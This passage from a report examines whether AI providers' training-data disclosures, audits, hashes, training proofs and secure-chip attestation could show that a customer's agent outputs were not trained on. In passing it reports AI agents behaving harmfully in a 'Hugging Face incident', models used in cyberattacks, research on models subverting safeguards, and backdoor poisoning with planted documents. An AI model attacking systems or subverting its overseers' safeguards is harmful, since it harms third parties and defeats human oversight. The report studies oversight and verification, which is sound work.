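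Truthfully answering no to both questions would be much more useful, because it would rule out any user's logs going directly into the training data. Some developers can make a similar statement. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model describes training only on licensed data, which excludes users' conversations.

The template covers synthetic data separately. A provider has to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and give some information about any other models that did. Using a model to clean or enrich existing data doesn't count as generating synthetic data, so a provider might argue that a model's summary of A's logs was only enrichment and leave that model out. Ratings could also be hard to find. If a dataset fits several categories, the provider reports it only in the most relevant one, so contractors' ratings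 of real chats might appear under user data or under human-labelled data.

### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI answered no to the question about interactions with the AI model and yes to the one about its other services. For individual users of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, "OpenAI may use interactions to train our models ...", subject to the users' settings and opt-outs.

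The two answers seem to contradict each other, since most people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT. They are consistent if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users while OpenAI was training it. A conversation with an older model in ChatGPT would then belong under the second answer. Someone who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on any conversations.

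The summary doesn't mention the API, but that isn't evidence that A's API logs were left out of the training set. API customers can opt in to sharing data with OpenAI, and the words "such as" show that ChatGPT and Codex may not be the only products covered.

B learns more from the answers on synthetic data. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the same two answers on user data and lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data. Together, the documents show that user data could reach Astra indirectly, through earlier models. Suppose A's sales analyst pasted the agent's reasoning into ChatGPT in January 2026 and opted out of training in March. OpenAI collected data for GPT-5.5 until about February, so it could have trained that model on her chat. GPT-5.5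 could then have written practice problems for Astra that reflected the chat, even though she had opted out months earlier.

This route is hard to trace further back. OpenAI also used unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models", and the list of its own models may be incomplete. "GPT-5.6" could refer to any of several versions. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol or Terra.

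The tracker grades summaries on transparency (how clear and complete they are) and usefulness (whether people can act on them). GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which evaluates OpenAI's earlier summary, scored the part on user data at 74% for transparency and 50% for usefulness, partly because the description of OpenAI's products was spread over several places.

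The grades mostly measure how well a provider filled in the template. Pleias, a French developer, got A+ on both measures for two of its models, but even a perfect summary wouldn't have to identify individual users. The template also requires more detail about websites than about users. When Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 scoring criteria, 46 concerned scraped data and only 14 user data.

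More detail about scraped websites could help A with the route through its public product pages. Large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that none had named specific websites by August 2026. In Astra's summary, OpenAI gives only categories, such as "community and general-interest sites". The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

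### The latest date in the summary

In the template, a provider has to give the month in which it last collected training data. That is close to the date that B couldn't find by testing an endpoint, and it could help B rule out text that A's agent wrote after that month.

For Astra, OpenAI reported "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". The model went on the market four weeks after that date. OpenAI may have meant that it collected nothing after 6 August, but the wording limits the dates of only some of the data. OpenAI also states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of training data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If those releases include GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, B can't assume that the August date still holds for the model its agent calls.

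B can learn a little from the dates of the web crawl. OpenAI reports crawling until about May 2026, so anything it collected between June and August came from somewhere else. That data could have come from users, but it could also have come from partners, contractors or other models.

If further training means the summary needs updating, the Commission requires providers to update it every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". If OpenAI trained Astra further on chats from October, the update might change only the summary's date, because OpenAI had already answered yes to the question about ChatGPT. Until that update, B's agent could run for months on weights newer than the published date suggests.

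The template also covers continual learning. It normally excludes text that a model reads while answering, unless the model "actively learns" from that text. A provider must indicate whether it keeps training the model on new data after the latest collection date. The AI Accountability Lab found no such indication in the summary for GPT-5.5, and Astra's summary doesn't have one either.

Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to publish a summary for models that went on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4.1 is one of these models, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027, so B might run its fine-tune until that day without ever seeing a summary of the base model's data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers could extend the transition by presenting new versions as updates of old models. OpenAI hasn't done this with GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra,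 which it declared to be new models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers were slow to publish summaries until the authorities could impose fines. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) was last updated on 30 July. The AI Office's powers to investigate and enforce took effect on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and has since found 80, though it still considers 46 models to be missing one.

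The AI Office took its first formal step within a month, sending providers requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks with the Office, and required them to provide summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) instead says that at least 30 companies received requests across both sets. The Commission didn't name the recipients. A later report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic, but in connection with cyberattacks by their models.

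A provider that breaks the rules on summaries risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the $6,000 that A could normally recover under its contract. A provider that trained on chats but reported using no user data would be making a false public statement, and the AI Office could demand records to check it.

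But under the Commission's notice, the Office won't check "whether specific content has been used or not". If A complained that its sentence about price wars was in a training set, the Office could examine whether the summary was accurate about user data in general, but it wouldn't search for the sentence.

The EU has considered going further for copyright holders. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), a Commission consultation that ran until 3 November asked about stricter record-keeping, independent audits and disclosure in court. It also raised a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a provider had used a protected work until the provider, which has the records, proved otherwise. The presumption might not help A, though, because copyright usually requires a human author and A's agent wrote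 the sentence.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use. According to a federal court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses at least twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection and the use of synthetic data. Developers must post the summary before releasing a system or substantially modifying one, and retraining or fine-tuning can count as a modification.

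User conversations aren't one of the twelve topics. The two closest items require a developer to state whether its datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information. AB 2013 takes both terms from California's consumer privacy law, which excludes de-identified data from personal information. The law's definition of aggregate consumer information covers information about groups and expressly excludes individual records that a company has de-identified. A properly de-identified chat could therefore fall under neither item. The developer would still have to describe its sources, but could do so very generally.

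OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about as general as the law allows. It describes datasets with trillions of tokens and says some of the data "may include personal information and aggregate consumer information". It covers OpenAI's systems collectively, so B can't use it to compare the model its agent used last year with the one it uses now.

xAI objects even to these disclosures, and sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025. The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that in January xAI asked the court to suspend the law during the case, arguing that it was too vague and forced the company to give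 up valuable information without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to block California's AI training data law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). His refusal left the law in force during xAI's appeal, in which the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta replied that the law only regulates commercial speech, by requiring facts that help people choose between AI products (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

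If California wins, developers will have to keep posting their summaries, but B still won't learn whether A's text was in the data.

### Incidents, audits and broken promises

Newer US laws for the most advanced models focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law requires a developer to describe its training data. A pipeline that accidentally sent A's logs into a training set probably wouldn't count as an incident under either law, since their definitions of an incident cover things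 like deaths, stolen weights and loss of control over a model.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. An engineer who revealed that a provider had trained on business logs would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

The EU also requires incident reports from providers of models with systemic risk, but only for models on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the main model behind that attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. This gap also matters for training data, because a provider could train an internal model on logs it had promised to exclude, then use that model to write training examples for a public one. The public model's summary would have to give some information about the internal model, but the provider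 wouldn't have to report the mistake as an incident unless it caused serious harm.

In January 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies that sell access to AI models against breaking promises not to train on customers' data, whether directly or through workarounds. A month later they added that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. These warnings are not binding, but they show how the FTC could apply existing consumer-protection law to a provider.

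Other companies besides Everalbum were also required to delete models. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any algorithms it had built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required Ring, which makes home security cameras, to delete models and other products derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

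Deleting a model would stop B's agent from running on those weights. A successor trained on the deleted model's outputs could still have some of the same influence, and the wording of the order would determine whether the provider had to delete the successor too.

If the FTC opens an investigation, it can demand internal records, including training logs, that A and B could never obtain. So a credible canary result might be more useful in a complaint to the FTC than in A's arbitration.

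### What one person can find out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people, not companies, so A has no right under it to access its business logs. If A's sales analyst lives in the EU, though, she can ask OpenAI about her personal account. Under Article 15, she can find out whether OpenAI processes her personal data, get a copy, and learn what OpenAI uses it for and how long it plans to keep it. OpenAI's reply should include the chats stored in her account. OpenAI might also confirm that it uses chats for training, but the GDPR doesn't expressly require it to list which models it trained on each chat.

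De-identification limits this right. Under Article 11, a company that can no longer tell whose data it holds doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer a request. The right of access then applies only if the person supplies something that identifies her data. The analyst could send OpenAI the exact text of her chat, but a search for it would probably miss anything derived from it. The GDPR doesn't apply to any remaining data that is truly anonymous, and that could include the advice to hold at 95 euros, the part relevant to B.

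She can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR if the provider relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training. The provider must then stop using her personal data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It can also refuse if it demonstrates that it can't identify her in the data. Like an opt-out, an objection doesn't by itself undo past training.

People who have never opened an account can also have rights, because their data may come from someone else's prompt or the public web. Anthropic's *Model training notice* explains how the company may process such data and what rights these people may have.

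None of this helps B directly. It can't request A's data, and the analyst's own request would only be about her.

### Trade secrets and what regulators can see

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything. Choosing data is one of the main ways a developer can make its model better than a rival's, and xAI told the court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding it. The Commission accepted much of this argument. It designed the template to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential, and it doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

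Detailed disclosure could also make models less secure. An attacker trying to plant 250 poisoned documents would benefit from knowing which websites a provider crawls and which filters it uses. Privacy is also a concern, because a public list of the customers whose logs went into a model would reveal who uses the provider, and more detail could expose what they use it for.

The trade-secret argument is weaker for a summary than for a full inventory. CAIDP objects that xAI claims protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems, because the companies control access to it. A provider would reveal very little about how to build a competing model by answering yes or no on whether it trained on business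 customers' logs, or by telling A privately whether it used data from A's own account.

A provider can report more sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. Article 53 already requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive, so a provider can explain its filters and data sources to the AI Office without revealing them to competitors. When personal data is involved, the GDPR also lets data protection authorities inspect the data itself.

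This largely answers the objection about trade secrets, but A and B still have two practical problems. First, the technical documentation under the AI Act describes the types of data and how they were selected, so the AI Office could read all of it without learning whether any of the data came from A's account. The office can demand more information to check that a provider complies with the Act, but the Act doesn't prohibit training on A's logs. Second, even if an official found A's sentence in a training set, the confidentiality rules that made the provider willing to cooperate would probably prevent the official from telling B.

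## Proposals to disclose and verify where training data came from

An official who finds A's sentence in a training set may have to keep the finding confidential, but the provider could choose to disclose it. B would then have to trust the provider. Some proposals reduce the need for that trust by letting outsiders inspect the data, and others use mathematics or tamper-resistant chips to let B check certain claims itself.

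These methods apply at different points in the chain from A's outputs (X) to the training set (D), the new weights (W) and the behaviour of B's agent (Y). Disclosure and inspection mostly concern the step from X to D. The technical methods work best on the later steps, where they can show which data produced a model and which model answered a request.

### Voluntary records

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, as an electronic component comes with a specification sheet. The questions include when the data was collected, whether the people in it knew about the collection, how the creators cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw version. If a provider published a datasheet for its post-training data, B could at least learn which months of chats it covered.

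The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, reconstructs such records for datasets that already exist. In its first large audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 public text datasets. They found that popular hosting sites left out the licence more than two-thirds of the time. If public datasets are missing this much information, a provider may also struggle to reconstruct the history of its own. The Initiative can't reconstruct it for the provider because customer logs aren't public.

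*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although the team had made some indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

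Two indicators cover usage data, the index's term for data from a developer's own products. A developer gets one point for naming the five largest sources it trains on, and another for explaining how it tells users that it trains on their data. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI neither point. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has since named ChatGPT and Codex as sources, so the first score may be out of date. But a developer can earn the first point just by naming a chatbot and a social media platform. B couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether the chats came from personal or business accounts, or when people wrote them.

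### A release statement that B could use

B would need a provider to publish a statement with every new model and update it whenever the weights change. The table shows what the statement might contain, with entries for an invented model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment data by product and tier | Personal chat plans, unless the user opted out; API projects that opted in; no business chat plans or fine-tuning files |
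| Collection dates | Chats and API logs from 1 June 2025 to 28 February 2026 |
| Post-training cut-off | No new examples, prompts or ratings after 30 April 2026 |
| Reward models and classifiers | Trained on clicks and ratings from personal plans up to 30 April 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Written by two earlier models, whose own statements also apply |
| Log of weight changes | First weights served on 1 June 2026; an adapter added on 14 July; a separate statement for each |

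Suppose A's agent wrote its sentence about price wars on 10 March 2026. The chats and API logs in this example end before that date, so the sentence can't be among them. But if A's sales analyst pasted it into her personal account in late March and clicked a thumbs-up, her click could still have trained the reward model. A statement with only one collection date would not show that feedback was collected after the chats and logs ended.

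Because of the entry on synthetic data, B also has to read the statements for the two earlier models and for any models that wrote data for those. If any of these models has no statement, B can't rule out that route. The statement also has to cover classifiers that select training data.

Publishing this information should cost little compared with training a model, because a provider needs most of it to run its own data pipeline. The statement leaves out the filters, the mix of sources and the names of customers, so trade secrets need not prevent disclosure.

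If the statement is complete and correct, it can show that A's API logs never entered D. But B can't detect a lie or a mistake just by reading the statement.

### The terms of access in August 2026

An auditor could check the statement against the provider's systems. The closest precedent is an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

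OpenAI set the dates that the team could investigate. Earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The team had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

This was much more access than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI expanded it when the team asked. But an auditor investigating what A's agent contributed to a training set would need different terms, which put training data in scope and gave her some assurance that she had all of it. METR's team planned a single two-day visit, but it returned to clarify how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again because the transcripts were incomplete. Even the final datasets lacked a small fraction of the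 relevant activity. An auditor can often show that an event happened despite a few missing records, but she can't show that A's text is absent, because the text may be in those records.

The amount of data is also a problem. METR's team couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". A provider's training set is vastly larger than that.

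METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators again. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor who told A that a provider had broken its promise might face the same pressure.

### Searching the data and taking parts of it out

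METR had asked for deeper access a month before that report, in a post published on 28 July 2026 that described how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what the researchers would need, including the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. METR also wants them to be able to run classifiers over training data, and it suggests ablations, which involve retraining the model without part of the data. It wants these tools to find the causes of AI misbehaviour, but they could also help A and B.

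In this kind of search, an LLM reads each training record and answers a question about it, such as whether it advises against undercutting a rival. This could find a paraphrase or a synthetic practice problem that a search for A's exact words would miss. But if the training set has a billion records and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the auditor gets a million false alarms. Finding such advice in D also wouldn't show that it came from A, because thousands of sellers, consultants and textbook writers have warned against price wars.

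An ablation measures influence more directly, by comparing the prices that models recommend when the provider trains them with and without A's logs. To average out chance, the provider needs several models of each kind. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, when prices vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the number of models needed in each group is roughly

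$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If recommended prices vary by 2 euros between runs and A's logs shift them by 2 euros, the provider needs about 16 models in each group. If the logs shift prices by only 50 cents, it needs about 256. No provider would retrain a leading model 512 times to answer one customer's question. It could repeat only the post-training. It could also look for a larger effect by removing every pricing conversation, but then the result would no longer be about A alone. A null result would only set an upper limit on the size of the effect.

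Canaries become much more useful when the provider cooperates. Outside tests can't distinguish between a provider that ignores A's logs and one that trains on them after removing the codes. An auditor inside the provider can search for the codes at each stage of the data pipeline:

1. She opens ordinary business accounts and plants 3,000 conversations, each with its own random code. The engineers who run the pipeline don't know which accounts are hers.
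2. She plants similar conversations in personal accounts that allow training. These should turn up, and if none do, her search may be broken or the provider may sample too few chats for the test to work.
3. When the provider assembles the next training set, she searches for the codes right after the step that selects records, before deduplication or filtering can remove them.

If she finds none of the 3,000 business codes and her search works, she can say with 95% confidence that the provider selects fewer than 0.1% of business conversations. But if business customers have a billion conversations, almost a million of them could still enter the training set. The limit also applies to A's logs only if no misconfigured project treats them differently from hers.

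Customer data could also leak from each auditor. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but the provider's customers would have reason to ask how an auditor stores copies of their logs.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Both have started to do this, but on quite different terms.

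On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic considers some training information too commercially sensitive to publish, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This is roughly what B needs, because B doesn't have to see A's logs if somebody it trusts can confirm that the logs were not in the training set.

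Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of the three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

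News reports disagree about whether METR can see customer data, the part that matters most to A. NDTV reports that customer data is off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists it among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. If NDTV is right, METR can't search A's logs for messages, but it might still be able to examine the software that is supposed to exclude business accounts. If CNA is right, METR could perhaps search the logs and publish a general conclusion.

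OpenAI's programme started a month later. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to source code, model checkpoints and "training and evaluation data", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. That could in principle include everything an auditor would need to look for A's text, but each assessor has a specific task:

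- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether training encourages this.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans a separate assessment of monitoring.
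- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks includes checking whether business customers' data stayed out of training.

The rules on publication could also keep evidence about training data from outsiders. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned informally that some API logs had ended up in a training set, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI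 to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI may also withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that it falls short of the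 employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. I agree, although even full employee-level access would help B only if somebody used it to investigate customer data.

### Fixing a dataset with a hash

Cryptography lets a provider commit to a dataset without showing it to anyone. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The provider hashes each training record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left, called the root. If the provider publishes the root, it can't later change a record without changing the root.

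The provider can prove that a record was in the dataset by revealing one hash from each level of this tree. For a billion records, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If the provider sorts the records by hash before building the tree, it can also prove that a record is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the record's hash would fall between.

A could therefore hash its sentence about price wars and ask the provider to prove that the dataset doesn't contain it, which the provider could do without revealing the text of any other record. But the proof would rule out only an exact copy stored as its own record. Changing "95 euros" to "€95" produces a completely different hash, and so does placing the sentence in a longer conversation.

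Hashing a dataset takes almost no computation compared with training on it. But a published hash alone doesn't show that the provider trained on that dataset, because it could publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on another.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close this gap. They define proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Applied to B's provider, their approach works roughly like this:

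1. Before training, the provider commits to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents it from choosing starting weights that already contain hidden training.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point, and commits to its hash.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
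4. The verifier checks that these match the commitments, then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares her weights with the saved ones. They should be very close, though rarely identical, because hardware introduces small numerical differences.
5. For the rest of the run, she uses a cheaper test based on memorisation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text that it has just trained on.

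For step 5, write D_i for the data that the provider claims to have used between checkpoints W_i and W_{i+1}, V for some held-out text, and ℓ for the average loss. A simplified version of the test computes

$$\Delta_i = \big[\ell(D_i;W_i)-\ell(D_i;W_{i+1})\big]-\big[\ell(V;W_i)-\ell(V;W_{i+1})\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the model improved on the claimed data, and the second is how much it improved on text in general. Δ_i should be clearly positive if the provider used D_i and close to zero if it used something else.

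This method can catch a provider that lists data it didn't use. B has the opposite worry, that the provider used A's logs and left them off the list. One customer's logs would be a small addition to the training data, and a small addition hardly changes how well the model predicts everything else. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect small additions, such as a few documents planted to create a backdoor.

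Repeating more of the training would help, but it takes a lot of computing power. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 50 of them at random, using about 5% of the original computing power. If the provider slipped extra data into 100 stretches, she has a more than 99% chance of picking at least one of them. If it put all of A's logs into a single stretch, she has only a 5% chance of picking it, and even then the difference between her result and the provider's might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

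The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which are among a provider's most valuable secrets. She could inspect them in the provider's own data centre, but B would still have to trust her.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else, so no trusted verifier is needed. Here the statement would be that running a stated training procedure on a dataset with one published hash produces exactly the model with another published hash. If the provider had trained on even one undeclared record, it could not produce a valid proof.

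Producing the proof is harder than checking it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen, which was tested on an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check a proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each 16-image training step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. An earlier system, zkDL (2023), needed less than a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size, because it used graphics processors and a method designed for them.

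Liao, Wang and colleagues handled much larger models in *zkLoRA* (2025) by proving only the fine-tuning of small adapters. They reported results for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, probably the largest in this line of work at the time. A provider could eventually use this method to prove to a customer that a fine-tuned adapter came from the customer's file alone, but the proof wouldn't cover how the provider trained the base model. These systems are still far from being able to prove a leading provider's complete training run, which includes pretraining, reward models and reinforcement learning.

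### Chips that attest to a model

Even a perfect proof of training applies only to the weights named in it, and the provider could answer B's requests with others. Secure hardware can connect a request to particular weights. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and they contain a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. B could use one like this:

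1. B's agent sends a random number to the server.
2. The chip hashes the software and the weights that it has loaded, and signs these hashes together with the random number. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature.
3. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones that the provider has published.
4. B's agent sends its pricing request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

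Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, already uses attestation for some AI requests from its devices. A device sends data only to servers that can show they run software from a public log. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical LLM queries by less than 7% on one kind of Nvidia chip.

If B's provider adopted this, B could use dates without relying on behavioural tests to detect a changed model. Suppose the provider published the hash of the weights in a public, dated log on 1 March, and the chip confirms that the same weights answered B's request in August. Then nothing A's agent wrote on 10 March can have shaped those weights. A closed model would give B the same assurance as an open model that B had downloaded before 10 March.

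The attestation has to cover everything that affects the answer, including the system prompt, any safety classifier and any other model that might handle the request.

Secure chips are better at stopping remote attackers than someone who can open the machine, and the provider can open its own servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of secure Intel and AMD servers. They extracted attestation keys and showed that the keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. A provider that did this could sign false statements about its weights, but it would have to cheat deliberately, so attestation still protects well against mistakes.

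### Proving that something is missing

Suppose all of this worked. The provider publishes the hash of D, proves that training on D produced W, and shows with secure hardware that W answered B's request. B would know that the training data was D and nothing else:

$$W = T(D,s)$$

where T is the training procedure and s is the random seed. But B wants to know whether anything in D came from A. Write Anc(D) for the records in D together with everything that somebody used to make them, such as the chats behind a synthetic example or the ratings behind a score. Let X be the set of everything A's agent wrote. Ruling out the channel means showing that the two have nothing in common:

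$$\mathrm{Anc}(D) \cap X = \varnothing$$

The first equation doesn't imply the second. A provider could give a valid proof that it trained on D even if D included 50 practice problems based on the analyst's chat, and the proof would confirm that the model had learned from those problems.

To prove the second equation, the provider would have to keep a history of each record from the moment it entered the logs. Each time a program filtered, summarised or rewrote data, secure hardware could sign a receipt containing the hashes of the input, the program and the output. An auditor could follow the receipts back from D and check that no branch started in A's API account.

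The receipts would be only as reliable as the labels first attached to the data. A record from B's own account can contain A's prices, and a page from a web crawl can contain text that A's agent wrote for a marketplace. Nobody would have labelled either as A's. For the analyst's personal account, the provider would have to keep the link to her identity that it now removes for her privacy. If it kept a coarser label instead, such as "personal plan, March 2026", it could exclude everyone in that group but could not exclude only A's staff.

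Reward models make complete records less useful. If one of A's ratings helped to train a reward model, A becomes an ancestor of every answer that the model scored, and of every later model that learned from those answers. After a few generations, a strict record would list almost every eligible customer as an ancestor of almost every answer and model. The record would be accurate, but B couldn't use it to distinguish a negligible influence from one that changed prices. The provider could omit influences below some threshold, but it would first have to measure them, again using ablations or an approximation that takes less compute.

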